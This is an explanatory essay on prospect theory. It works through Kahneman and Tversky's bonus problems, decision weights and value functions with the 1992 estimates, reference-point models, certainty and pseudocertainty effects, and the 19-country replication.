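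A fairer test of the wording would keep the amounts from Problems 11 and 12 but show one group the gains or losses and another group the final sums. If choices differed between the two problems only in the first group, it would probably be because people hadn't added the bonus to the outcomes.

### Real money and real losses

None of these replications paid people according to their choices in Problems 11 and 12. A skeptic might say that people gamble freely with imaginary losses and would be more careful with real ones.

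Kahneman and Tversky anticipated objections to their use of hypothetical questions and argued that the alternatives had serious drawbacks. Researchers can't measure probabilities and utilities precisely enough from everyday economic behaviour for a close test, and laboratory gambles for money usually involve small stakes and many repetitions of similar choices. Hypothetical questions let Kahneman and Tversky ask about large sums, on the assumption that people often know how they would behave and have no special reason to hide it.

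Later evidence is fairly reassuring about hypothetical choices in general. Ruggeri and colleagues cite four studies, one of them by two members of their own team, in which real money did not substantially change people's answers. Kalinowski instead offered students points towards passing a course. When he repeated Kahneman and Tversky's Problem 3 and its mirror image, 62 percent took a sure gain of 3,000 over an 80 percent chance of 4,000 (80 percent in 1979), and 69 percent gambled when the same amounts were losses (92 percent in 1979). The reversal still appeared but was weaker, though the incentive may not be the reason, since his students and procedure also differed from those of 1979. These problems do not test invariance, because they have no bonus.

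Real losses are harder to study than real gains because researchers can rarely take money from volunteers. They usually give participants money at the start and let them lose some of it, as in Problem 12. Participants who combine the payment with the later deduction see no loss, since they leave with at least as much as they brought. Those who treat the payment as already theirs experience the deduction as a loss. A paid experiment on losses therefore usually has to assume how participants treat the payment, which is what Problems 11 and 12 test.

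For the same reason, this pair would be unusually easy to test with real money. Researchers could give some participants 10 dollars and others 20, offer each group the corresponding choice, and pay out the results. Every participant would leave with 10, 15 or 20 dollars. But these sums are much smaller than those in the original problems, so the results would not show how people choose when a large part of a month's income is at stake.

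### What a successful replication can settle

Some researchers doubt that we learn much about prospect theory by repeating the 1979 problems. *The Limited Value of Replicating Classic Patterns of Prospect Theory*, a commentary on the 19-country study, welcomes the result but argues that the study confuses the problems' historical importance with their theoretical importance. Kahneman and Tversky chose the problems to show where expected utility theory fails and to outline an alternative. The problems are too few and too similar to measure how strongly a given person dislikes losses or distorts probabilities.

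The commentary adds that a successful replication cannot show that prospect theory is true, because several rival theories make similar predictions. A failed replication would not necessarily refute the theory either, since it is compatible with many patterns of choice, including some that differ from those reported in 1979.

Researchers have meanwhile found choices that prospect theory gets wrong. The commentary gives this example:

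| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 80% chance of $110, 10% chance of $44, 10% chance of $40 | 80% chance of $110, 10% chance of $96, 10% chance of $10 |
| Second choice | 80% chance of $96, 10% chance of $44, 10% chance of $40 | 90% chance of $96, 10% chance of $10 |

The second choice is the same as the first, except that the shared prize is $96 instead of $110. In Option 2, this prize merges with the $96 already there, for a total chance of 90 percent. According to prospect theory, anyone who prefers Option 1 in one choice should prefer it in the other, but most people take Option 2 in the first choice and Option 1 in the second.

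In the 19-country study, Ruggeri and colleagues report that, averaged over all their comparisons, prospect theory can account for 91 percent of people's pairs of choices and expected utility theory for 44 percent. This comparison gives prospect theory too much credit, because the theory permits more patterns of answers. Each pair of problems has four possible patterns. Expected utility theory permits the two consistent ones, while prospect theory permits those two and a reversal in one direction. If people answered at random, prospect theory would therefore account for 75 percent of the pairs and expected utility theory for 50 percent. Comparing the two kinds of reversal is more informative, because random answers would produce equal numbers of each. Reversals in the direction that prospect theory allows made up 47 percent of the pairs, and those in the other direction made up 9 percent.

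The commentary is right that the replication does not establish prospect theory, and Ruggeri and colleagues agree that their findings do not make it a fact. They defend the replication by arguing that a failure would have pointed to serious problems with the original theory. There is a stronger defence for Problems 11 and 12, because their argument against expected utility theory rests on the matching final sums and not on prospect theory. The commentary's example uses only gains, with no bonus and no change of description. A theory that explained those lotteries better than prospect theory would still have to explain why, in all 19 countries, more people gambled when the same final sums were described as losses.

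## How prospect theory produces the reversal

Prospect theory splits a choice into two phases. People first edit the options by simplifying them and settling what counts as a gain or a loss. They then evaluate the edited options and choose the one with the higher value. The reversal depends on both phases. Editing turns two problems with the same final sums into a choice between gains and a choice between losses. In the evaluation phase, people then value the sure option more highly when choosing between gains and the gamble more highly when choosing between losses.

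### Editing: how the bonus drops out

Kahneman and Tversky describe half a dozen editing operations, two of which are mainly responsible for the reversal. In cancellation, the step behind the isolation effect, people discard the bonus because both options include it. In coding, they classify the remaining outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually what they currently have. Most of the 1979 respondents apparently counted the bonus as money they already had.

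Cancellation saves effort, and a shared component can't make one option better than the other. But cancellation can still affect the choice, because people can divide the same final sums into shared and distinctive parts in more than one way. They can treat an even chance of ending up 1,000 or 2,000 richer as either a sure 1,000 plus a possible gain or a sure 2,000 minus a possible loss. Respondents seem to accept the division that each problem's wording suggests.

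People can cancel the bonus even if their wealth affects how they value gains and losses. Kahneman and Tversky compare a person's attitude to money to a book in which each page shows the value of gains and losses at a different level of wealth. The curves differ from page to page and probably get straighter as wealth rises. But moderate changes in wealth hardly affect how a person ranks prospects, so a single page is a good enough approximation for both problems.

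### Evaluation: values and decision weights

Each of the four options has only one outcome other than zero. Under the 1979 theory, the value of such an option is

$$V(x, p) = \pi(p)\,v(x),$$

where $v$ is the value function, which assigns a number to each gain or loss, and $\pi(p)$ is the decision weight that replaces the probability $p$. A sure outcome has a weight of 1.

The value function is zero at the reference point and gets flatter in both directions away from it, so it is concave for gains and convex for losses. A gain of 1,000 is therefore worth less than twice as much as a gain of 500, and a loss of 1,000 hurts less than twice as much as a loss of 500. The function is also steeper for losses than for gains, which represents loss aversion.

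Kahneman and Tversky tested the curvature of the value function by offering a choice between a 25 percent chance of winning 6,000 and a gamble with a 25 percent chance of winning 4,000 and another 25 percent chance of winning 2,000. Every outcome has the same probability, so the decision weights are equal and cancel. For the 82 percent who chose the two smaller prizes, $v(6{,}000) < v(4{,}000) + v(2{,}000)$, as a concave curve implies. When the amounts were losses, 70 percent preferred the single chance of losing 6,000, which fits a convex curve.

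A decision weight measures how much a probability counts in a choice, which can differ from how likely the person thinks the event is. Someone who is sure a coin is fair may still give a prize less than half its full value when it depends on a toss. Kahneman and Tversky expected the weight for a probability of one half to be below one half. In their 1984 article, they point out that underweighting moderate and high probabilities makes a possible gain less attractive and a possible loss less frightening.

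A person makes both majority choices if

$$\pi(\tfrac{1}{2}) < \frac{v(500)}{v(1{,}000)} \quad \text{and} \quad \pi(\tfrac{1}{2}) < \frac{v(-500)}{v(-1{,}000)}.$$

Both ratios on the right are greater than one half because the value function flattens, and the left side is less than one half because people underweight an even chance. Any value function and decision weight with these properties will therefore produce the reversal.

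### The calculation with the 1992 estimates

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on these curves. They asked 25 graduate students to compare gambles with lists of sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. From the choices they worked out each gamble's cash equivalent, the sure amount that a person finds as good as the gamble. They then fitted the following formulas, with separate decision weights for gains ($w^+$) and losses ($w^-$):

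$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \geq 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

$$w^+(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma})^{1/\gamma}}, \qquad w^-(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta})^{1/\delta}}.$$

The median estimates were 0.88 for both $\alpha$ and $\beta$, 2.25 for the loss-aversion coefficient $\lambda$, 0.61 for $\gamma$ and 0.69 for $\delta$. An even chance then has a weight of about 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses. These estimates give the following values for Problems 11 and 12 after the bonus has dropped out.

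| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A: even chance of winning 1,000 | $0.421 \times 1{,}000^{0.88}$ | 184 |
| B: win 500 | $500^{0.88}$ | 237 |
| C: even chance of losing 1,000 | $-2.25 \times 0.454 \times 1{,}000^{0.88}$ | −446 |
| D: lose 500 | $-2.25 \times 500^{0.88}$ | −534 |

Prospect theory predicts a preference for the sure gain B over the gamble A, because A has only about 0.77 times the value of B. It predicts a preference for the gamble C over the sure loss D, because C's value is only about 0.84 times as negative as D's.

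Neither choice is close. For this person, an even chance of winning 1,000 is worth a sure gain of about 374, which is within the range Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979. An even chance of losing 1,000 is as bad as a sure loss of about 408.

Repeating the calculation with only the value function's curvature, then with only the probability weights, shows how much each contributes. The first calculation sets the weight of an even chance to exactly one half, and the second uses a value function that is a straight line on each side of the reference point.

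| Ingredients | Gamble's value relative to the sure gain | Gamble's pain relative to the sure loss |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature and weights | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Curvature alone | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Weights alone | 0.84 | 0.91 |

A figure below 1 means that the person takes the sure gain, or gambles to avoid the sure loss. Either underweighting or curvature alone is therefore enough to produce the reversal. Underweighting contributes more than curvature to the effect for gains, and the two contribute about equally for losses.

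These figures describe a median participant, and the data are noisy. When the students valued the same gamble in two sessions, their answers had an average correlation of only 0.55. The direction of the effect was much more consistent than its size, since all 25 students had estimated weights below one half for an even chance, with both gains and losses. But none of the gambles came with a bonus, so the experiment supports the theory's account of the evaluation phase but does not test cancellation.

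The calculation also doesn't predict what share of people will choose each option. It loosely fits the 1979 results, since it gives a stronger preference for the sure gain than for the gamble on losses, and the majority in Problem 11 was larger. To predict 84 and 69 percent, the theory would need another rule for how people differ or make mistakes.

### Why loss aversion does not explain the reversal

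It is tempting to say that people gamble in Problem 12 because they hate losing. But in prospect theory the strength of loss aversion makes no difference to this choice. The gamble beats the sure loss if

$$-\lambda\, w^-(\tfrac{1}{2}) \times 1{,}000^{0.88} > -\lambda \times 500^{0.88}.$$

Dividing both sides by $-\lambda \times 500^{0.88}$ reverses the inequality and leaves

$$w^-(\tfrac{1}{2}) \times 2^{0.88} < 1.$$

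Both options in Problem 12 are losses, so the loss-aversion coefficient multiplies both and cancels when they are compared. A person who weighs losses ten times as heavily as gains would make the same choice as one who weighs them equally. Loss aversion plays no part in Problem 11 either, because neither option involves a loss once the bonus is left out.

With loss aversion but no curvature or underweighting, the person would be indifferent in both problems. An even chance of losing 1,000 would be as bad as a sure loss of 500, no matter how strong the loss aversion was.

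Loss aversion matters when a gamble could end in either a gain or a loss, and it makes people more cautious about such gambles. Most of the undergraduates in a sample that Kahneman and Tversky describe refused to stake $10 on a coin toss if they stood to win less than $30. In the 1992 experiment, the median participant wanted a possible gain of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100. So if loss aversion did affect choices in Problem 12, it would probably push people towards the sure option, which most of the 1979 respondents rejected.

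The coefficient of 2.25 could still affect the size of the majority if people choose more consistently when the options differ more in value. The difference is 54 in Problem 11 and 88 in Problem 12, where it would be only 39 without the coefficient. Problem 12 should then have had the larger majority, but in 1979 it had the smaller one.

### Pairs of problems with other odds

The same mechanism does not predict the reversal at every probability. People tend to overweight small probabilities, so they like gambles with a small chance of a prize and will pay to avoid a small risk of a large loss.

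A choice like the one in Problems 11 and 12, but for $100, can be written in two versions. In the gain version, a person has a bonus and some chance of winning $100 more. In the loss version, the bonus is $100 larger and the person has the complementary chance of losing $100. A 5 percent chance of winning therefore corresponds to a 95 percent chance of losing.

If people cancel the bonus, the median cash equivalents that Tversky and Kahneman measured for gambles without a bonus should also apply here. The table converts them into the amount a person keeps above the lower final sum. For example, participants found a 50% chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $42, which would leave $58 of the extra $100.

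| Chance of keeping the extra $100 | Expected value | Equivalent sure sum, gain version | Equivalent sure sum, loss version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $14 | $16 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 | $37 |
| 50% | $50 | $36 | $58 |
| 75% | $75 | $52 | $76.50 |
| 95% | $95 | $78 | $92 |

Suppose the sure option always equals the gamble's expected value. At even odds of $100, a person takes the sure $50 in the gain version, where the gamble is worth only $36 to them, but gambles in the loss version, where it is worth $58. With a 5 percent chance of $100, the gamble is worth more than the sure $5 in both versions, so the person gambles in both. With a 95 percent chance, the person takes the sure $95 in both. At these two probabilities, the descriptions lead to the same choice even though the person has cancelled the bonus in both versions.

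A different sure sum could still produce the reversal at 95 percent. The gamble is worth $78 in the gain version and $92 in the loss version, so a person offered a sure $85 should take it in the gain version and refuse it in the loss version. The odds in Problems 11 and 12 are therefore favourable for showing the effect when the sure option equals the gamble's expected value. Failure to find a reversal at very high or very low odds would not by itself count against prospect theory.

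### What the theory leaves open

All these calculations assume that people cancel the bonus first. Suppose a respondent in Problem 12 instead starts by adding the 2,000 to each outcome. The options are then an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, and a sure 1,500. Both contain a sure 1,000. If the respondent splits this off and cancels it, the choice is between an even chance of winning 1,000 and a sure gain of 500. This is the same choice as in Problem 11, so the respondent should take the sure option.

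Kahneman and Tversky acknowledge that the result of editing can depend on the order of the operations, and that this order probably varies with the options and how the researcher displays them. They leave the details aside and apply the theory to problems whose edited form they consider clear. Their list of operations includes splitting a sure amount off a prospect but not adding one to it, so the 1979 theory has no editing step that produces asset integration. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman still wrote that "no formal theory of framing is available", although they thought researchers had learned a fair amount about the rules of framing.

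The choice of reference point makes just as much difference. The next table applies the 1992 estimates to both problems with four possible reference points.

| Reference point | Problem 11 | Problem 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial wealth plus the stated bonus | sure option | gamble |
| Initial wealth | sure option | sure option |
| Initial wealth plus 1,500 | sure option | sure option |
| Initial wealth plus 2,000 | gamble | gamble |

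Only the reference point in the first row changes with the description, and only that one produces the reversal. A person who measures outcomes from any fixed reference point will make the same choice in both problems. To violate invariance, a person must therefore value outcomes as gains and losses and also let the bonus shift the reference point.

Kahneman and Tversky give examples in which the reference point is not current wealth. A worker who finds an unexpected tax deduction in a monthly pay cheque experiences it as a loss, not a smaller gain. A business owner who gets through a slump better than competitors may see a small loss as a gain.

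One of Kahneman and Tversky's examples closely resembles the bonus problems. A person who has lost 2,000 in a business venture must choose between a sure gain of 1,000 and an even chance of winning 2,000 or nothing. If the person has not yet adapted to the loss, they will probably see the options as a sure loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing 2,000 or nothing, and so be more inclined to gamble.

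Here the person adds an earlier loss to the new outcomes, but in Problem 12 most respondents seem not to have added an earlier gain. Prospect theory is consistent with both, because people may adapt quickly to some changes and slowly to others. But without a rule for how quickly they adapt, researchers can't always predict the choice.

Kahneman and Tversky predict that when people formulate a decision in terms of total assets, their reference point is zero wealth and their value function is probably concave throughout. They suggest that describing decisions this way may be the most effective way to stop people from taking risks to avoid losses. Stating the final sums in Problem 12 should therefore move people towards the sure option.

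### Earlier winnings and losses

Later experiments found that people do sometimes combine earlier outcomes with new ones. In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, Thaler and Johnson (1990) studied how people choose after a gain or a loss, partly with real money. People took more risks after a gain, which Thaler and Johnson called the house money effect, from the casino expression for gambling with winnings. After a loss, people found a gamble especially attractive if it gave them a chance to break even. When it didn't, they were mostly less willing to take risks after a loss, according to the summary of the work in *The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*.

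If people always cancelled earlier outcomes, those outcomes would not affect their later choices. Thaler and Johnson proposed a different rule, quasi-hedonic editing, in which people keep a later gain separate from their earlier winnings but subtract a later loss from those winnings as long as the winnings cover it. Losing some of the winnings then feels like a smaller gain.

The 1992 value function shows how this could work. A person who has just won 100 is offered a coin toss to win or lose 50. This example ignores decision weights. A separate gain of 50 has a value of 31 and an ordinary loss of 50 has a value of −70, so the person would normally refuse. But if the person subtracts the loss from the winnings, it reduces a gain of 100 to a gain of 50, which lowers its value by only 26. The bet is then attractive, provided the gain is still valued separately at 31. If the person also added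 the gain to the winnings, the bet would be slightly unattractive, because going from 100 to 150 would add only 25.

This rule does not produce the reversal in the bonus problems. In Problem 11 the new gains stay separate from the bonus, so the person takes the sure 500 as before. In Problem 12 the person subtracts the losses from the 2,000, so the options become an even chance of gaining 1,000 or 2,000 and a sure gain of 1,500. With the 1992 estimates, the gamble has a value of 591 and the sure gain has a value of 624, so the person again takes the sure option.

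The rule was designed to explain risk-taking after a gain, but it should make people more cautious in Problem 12. Both effects occur because the rule stops people from seeing outcomes as losses. In the coin toss, this removes the loss aversion that had made the person refuse. Loss aversion doesn't affect the choice in Problem 12, where the rule instead removes the convex curve that had made the person gamble.

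A looser reading of the house money effect fits the reversal. The bonus is twice as large in Problem 12, and people with more free money may feel readier to gamble. Researchers could test this by giving people the larger bonus and then offering them the choice between gains from Problem 11. More of them should gamble than in the original problem if the size of the bonus matters, but not if people cancel the bonus.

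The evidence on how earlier outcomes affect risk taking is also mixed. Peng, Miao and Xiao (2013), in *Why are gainers more risk seeking*, reproduced the house money effect in two-stage gambles with students. They compared several ways of presenting the earlier gain, including one based on quasi-hedonic editing, and proposed that people care little about losing money they have just won. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?*, a study of individual bets on horse races, reports riskier bets after gains and more cautious ones after losses, though it notes that other researchers have found the opposite. The bettors also wanted to break even, but this did not necessarily lead them to take greater risks.

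### Expectations as the reference point

In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin tried to supply the missing general rule for the reference point. They proposed that it is what a person recently expected to happen. An employee who expected a salary of $50,000 will see $40,000 as a loss, even if it is more than they earned before. Kőszegi and Rabin assume rational expectations, meaning that people correctly predict the situations they will face and what they will choose in them.

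In this model, a person's utility has two parts. One depends on final wealth, as in the standard theory. The other depends on gains and losses relative to expectations:

$$u(w \mid r) = m(w) + \mu\big(m(w) - m(r)\big).$$

Here $w$ is final wealth, $r$ is the wealth the person expected, $m$ is ordinary utility, and $\mu$ has the same general shape as prospect theory's value function. A person who expected several possible outcomes compares the actual outcome with each and averages the results, weighting each by its probability. The model has no decision weights. For modest sums, $m$ is nearly a straight line, so attitudes to risk depend mainly on $\mu$.

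Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, illustrate the role of expectations with an insurance decision. A person faces an even chance of paying $100 and can avoid the risk by buying insurance for $55. If they had expected to pay nothing, both options are losses, and they prefer to gamble, as in prospect theory. If they had expected to buy the insurance, paying $55 is neither a gain nor a loss, but going without means an even chance of gaining $55 or losing $45. When losses count about twice as much as gains, they buy the insurance.

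For the bonus problems, the prediction depends on when respondents come to expect the bonus. If they already expect to keep it when they learn about the choice, the reference point is 1,000 above their initial wealth in Problem 11 and 2,000 above it in Problem 12. They then choose the sure gain in Problem 11 and the gamble in Problem 12. Without decision weights, the whole effect comes from the curvature of $\mu$. If $\mu$ has the 1992 exponent of 0.88, the gamble's value is 0.92 times that of the sure option in both problems.

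If the bonus and the choice both come as a surprise, respondents' reference point is still their initial wealth. Every final sum in both problems is then a gain, so the curvature of $\mu$ favours the sure option in both.

Respondents who had foreseen the whole situation would also choose consistently, because both problems offer the same possible final sums and therefore the same plans. Someone who plans to take the sure option expects 1,500 and sees the gamble as an even chance of gaining or losing 500, which loss aversion makes unattractive. Someone who plans to gamble expects either 1,000 or 2,000 and may prefer to keep to that plan. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people choose the best plan they know they will carry out. In both problems, that plan is to take the sure option, because someone who expects it and takes it never feels a loss.

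If earlier expectations set the reference point, the reversal requires respondents to treat the bonus as already expected, although they read about it only a moment before the options. The 1979 wording may have encouraged this, since it described the bonus as already given. But the shift towards gambling on losses also appeared in the 19-country study, which presented the bonus as part of a game. Either people come to expect an imaginary bonus almost immediately, or something other than earlier expectations sets the reference point.

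An experiment could help decide between these possibilities by varying the delay between the bonus and the choice. If expectations set the reference point and take time to form, the reversal should be weak when people learn about both at once and stronger when they have a day to get used to the money. If people cancel whatever the options share, the delay should make no difference.

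## What certainty adds to gains and to losses

The sure options, B in Problem 11 and D in Problem 12, both guarantee a final total of 1,500. Only the description changes, making the certain outcome a gain of 500 in Problem 11 and a loss of 500 in Problem 12.

Most people did not take the sure option both times, as they would if they simply liked knowing what they would end up with. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with smaller sums in dollars. One group imagined being $300 richer and chose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200. Another group imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200. The sure option left people in both groups $400 richer, and 72 percent of the first group took it, but 64 percent of the second group gambled.

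Kahneman and Tversky explain the opposite choices by proposing that certainty magnifies an outcome, making a gain more attractive and a loss harder to accept. Their evidence comes mainly from choices without a bonus.

### Sure gains

In Problem 3, 80 percent of 95 respondents chose a sure gain of 3,000 over an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Problem 4 divided both chances of winning by four, and 65 percent preferred a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000.

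No utility function allows both preferences. Give winning nothing a utility of zero. Preferring the sure 3,000 in Problem 3 implies

$$u(3{,}000) > 0.80\,u(4{,}000), \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{u(3{,}000)}{u(4{,}000)} > 0.80.$$

Preferring the chance of 4,000 in Problem 4 implies

$$0.20\,u(4{,}000) > 0.25\,u(3{,}000), \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{u(3{,}000)}{u(4{,}000)} < 0.80.$$

The choices violate the substitution axiom, a version of the independence axiom in which both prospects are mixed with a chance of getting nothing. Problem 4 offers a 25 percent chance of each option in Problem 3. For example, a 25 percent chance of playing a gamble with an 80 percent chance of 4,000 is a 20 percent chance of 4,000. Under the axiom, anyone who prefers one option in Problem 3 should prefer the corresponding option in Problem 4. Kahneman and Tversky report that over half the respondents violated expected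 utility theory.

Kahneman and Tversky called the extra weight people give to a certain outcome over a merely probable one the certainty effect. A prospect apparently loses more of its appeal when the chance of winning falls from 100 to 25 percent than when it falls from 80 to 20 percent, although both changes divide the chance by four.

A variation on Allais's paradox shows the effect with a much smaller risk. In Problem 1, 82 percent of 72 respondents chose a sure 2,400 over a gamble with a 33 percent chance of 2,500, a 66 percent chance of 2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Problem 2 removes a 66 percent chance of 2,400 from both options. That leaves a 34 percent chance of 2,400 and a 33 percent chance of 2,500, and 83 percent chose the chance of 2,500. The same people answered both problems, and 61 percent made the majority choice in both.

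The effect also appears in medical decisions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 72 physicians to choose between treatments for a tumour. When one treatment guaranteed a normal life with an expected 18 more years, 65 percent preferred it to an 80 percent chance of 30 years. When the choice was between a 25 percent chance of 18 years and a 20 percent chance of 30 years, 68 percent preferred the chance of 30 years.

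Certainty seems to be the extreme case of a broader pattern. In Problem 7, 86 percent of respondents chose a 90 percent chance of 3,000 over a 45 percent chance of 6,000. In Problem 8, 73 percent chose a 0.1 percent chance of 6,000 over a 0.2 percent chance of 3,000. The smaller prize is twice as likely in both problems, but that advantage matters less when neither prize is likely. None of these options is certain, so a theory that gives extra weight only to certain outcomes would not explain the reversal.

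### Sure losses and the dislike of variance

One explanation for the choices between gains is that people like a high expected value but dislike variance, the spread of possible outcomes around their average. A sure 3,000 has no variance, which may make up for its lower expected value. In Problem 4 both options are risky, so the smaller prize has less of an advantage.

This explanation can work for gains. Suppose a person scores each prospect by its expected value minus 0.15 times its standard deviation, a measure of spread in units of money.

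| Option | Expected value | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 2,960 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 750 | 1,299 | 555 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 800 | 1,600 | 560 |

This person makes both majority choices. But when the amounts are losses, the sure loss scores −3,000 and the gamble scores −3,440, because the gamble has both a worse average and a wider spread. Anyone who dislikes variance to any degree should therefore accept the sure loss, but 92 percent chose the gamble. The bonus problems are just as hard to explain this way, because a person who dislikes variance would take the sure option in both.

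Kahneman and Tversky concluded that certainty increases the "aversiveness of losses as well as the desirability of gains". In prospect theory, this happens because probable outcomes have low decision weights. The same underweighting favours caution with gains and gambling with losses.

The certainty effect has the same structure for losses as for gains. When Kahneman and Tversky cut the chance of losing 4,000 from 80 to 20 percent and the chance of losing 3,000 from 100 to 25 percent, the share choosing to risk the larger loss fell from 92 to 42 percent. With 95 respondents, the 58 percent majority for the smaller loss can't be distinguished from an even split, but the drop from 92 percent is too large to attribute to chance.

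Kahneman and Tversky also cite an earlier study by Williams, in which every outcome moves down by the same amount from one choice to the next, much as it does in the bonus problems. Williams's participants were indifferent between getting nothing for sure and a gamble with a 65 percent chance of winning 100 and a 35 percent chance of losing 100. They were also indifferent between a sure loss of 100 and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of losing 200 and a 20 percent chance of losing nothing. In both cases the gamble leaves a person 100 better or worse off than the sure option, but people would take the gamble at a much lower chance of the better outcome when the sure option was a loss.

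### Certainty that depends on an earlier event

People also seem to value certainty when they buy protection against a loss. In Problem 9, a group of 95 Stanford students imagined they were undecided about insuring some property because the policy was barely worth its price. The insurer then offered "probabilistic insurance" for half the premium. If damage occurred, the customer had an even chance of paying the other half and receiving full cover. Otherwise the insurer would refund the payment and the customer would bear the whole loss. Eighty percent of the students turned down the offer.

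Under expected utility theory, a risk-averse person who is undecided about full insurance should want this policy. Let $w$ be the person's wealth, $x$ the possible loss, $p$ its probability and $y$ the full premium. Set $u(w-x) = 0$ and $u(w) = 1$. Being undecided about full insurance means that $u(w-y) = 1-p$. The probabilistic policy has an expected utility of

$$\tfrac{p}{2}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{p}{2}(1-p) + (1-p)\,u(w-\tfrac{y}{2}).$$

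The expected utility of probabilistic insurance is greater than $1-p$ if $u(w-y/2)$ is greater than $1-p/2$, the midpoint between $u(w)$ and $u(w-y)$. This is always true when $u$ is concave. The students refused the insurance anyway, which suggests that people value halving a risk less than removing the half that remains.

Ordinary insurance doesn't remove all risk, since a policy may cover theft but not fire. Kahneman and Tversky conjectured that people would still prefer such a policy to a probabilistic one with the same overall chance of an uncovered loss, because its coverage for theft is certain.

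Problem 10 tests how people treat this kind of conditional certainty. It describes a two-stage game with a 75 percent chance of ending at the first stage with no prize. Players who reach the second stage get either a sure 3,000 or an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but they must choose between these before the game starts. Choosing the 3,000 therefore gives a 25 percent chance of getting it, and choosing the gamble gives a 20 percent chance of 4,000. These are the same odds as in Problem 4, where 35 percent chose the 3,000. In the two-stage game, 78 percent of 141 respondents chose it, almost the same share as when the 3,000 was certain from the start.

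Tversky and Kahneman later named this the pseudocertainty effect. People treat an outcome as certain even though it depends on an earlier chance event. They apparently disregard the first stage's chance of failure, which both options share, just as respondents to Problems 11 and 12 disregard the bonus, so the 3,000 looks certain.

Kahneman and Tversky suggest that something similar happens in business. An investor in a venture that could fail might choose between a fixed return and a share of the earnings, either of which is paid only if the venture succeeds. The fixed return should have extra appeal because it is certain once the venture succeeds, although the investor could still lose everything.

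Regret is another possible explanation. A player who gambles in the second stage and loses knows that the other choice would have paid off. Someone who picks the 20 percent chance in the one-stage version and wins nothing can't be sure the other choice would have won. Tversky and Kahneman tested this explanation with prizes of $30 and $45, letting a tenth of the participants play for real. In the original version, 42 percent chose the smaller prize when they saw the overall odds, compared with 74 percent in the two-stage game. When the researchers linked the chance events so that both formats offered the same opportunities for regret, the effect was just as strong.

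The difference between Problems 4 and 10 also appeared in all 19 countries of the replication, and its size did not vary significantly between countries. However, most of the paid participants chose the other option in the two-stage game.

### Which reflections replicated

The reflection effect was the least reliable result in the 19-country study, but it failed mainly on certain problems. The table shows the share of the 1979 respondents who chose the larger but less likely amount, and the number of countries in which the later study found the effect.

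| Choice | Gains, 1979 | Losses, 1979 | Countries with the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure, or 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% | 92% | 19 |
| 90% chance of 3,000, or 45% chance of 6,000 | 14% | 92% | 19 |
| 0.2% chance of 3,000, or 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 73% | 30% | 16 |
| 25% chance of 3,000, or 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% | 42% | 3 |

The effect was most reliable when one option was certain or nearly certain, which fits the certainty account. It almost completely failed to appear in the bottom row because people had no clear preference to reverse. Across all countries, 51 percent chose the larger amount whether it was a gain or a loss.

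The second row shows that reflection doesn't require complete certainty, since a 90 percent chance was enough. Even with a sure option, reflection isn't always reliable. Another comparison, between a sure 5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000, replicated in only 12 countries. In 1979 most people had preferred the long shot for gains and the sure option for losses, the opposite of the majority choices in the bonus problems. Certainty therefore can't be the only influence, and the tendency to overweight tiny probabilities can have a stronger effect.

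A small change to Problems 11 and 12 could separate the effect of certainty from the effect of high probability. Researchers could replace the sure 500 in each problem with a 98 percent chance of 500, a 1 percent chance of 1,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The final sums would still match between the problems. If certainty itself matters, the difference in choices between the two problems should shrink noticeably, but if the curvature of the value function is mainly responsible, the difference should hardly change.

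### Certainty or noisy choice?

Problems 3 and 4 are the standard example of the common ratio effect, a shift towards the riskier option when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. Some economists have argued that random errors can produce this shift even in people whose underlying preferences fit expected utility theory.

Suppose people compare expected utilities but make errors of the same typical size in every choice. Problem 4 divides both chances of winning in Problem 3 by four, which also divides the difference in expected utility by four. Errors of the same size then reverse more choices, and the shares move towards an even split. If 80 percent choose the sure 3,000 in Problem 3, the logistic formula, a common model of such errors, implies that about 59 percent should choose the 3,000 in Problem 4. A researcher might mistake this drop for a certainty effect.

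McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking 900 people for valuations. Participants stated how much money would make one prospect as good as another, once with the higher chances and once with the reduced ones. The researchers found no systematic preference of the kind the common ratio effect seems to reveal. They also gave the same people ordinary choices and showed that noise can produce the effect in people who don't have the preference.

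In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) prove that a test based on average valuations is biased under several common models of noise unless people are exactly risk neutral. A person's errors may average out in units of utility, but not after a curved utility function converts them into money. The average valuations can then differ between the two tasks even if the person follows expected utility theory.

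How researchers measure preferences also matters for losses. In *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks* (2010), Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund found that participants who put prices on gambles showed the standard pattern, with caution about likely gains and risk seeking about likely losses, but choices between a gamble and its expected value did not follow it. The common ratio effect, by contrast, seems to be easier to find in choices than in valuations. Neither method is obviously closer to what people really prefer.

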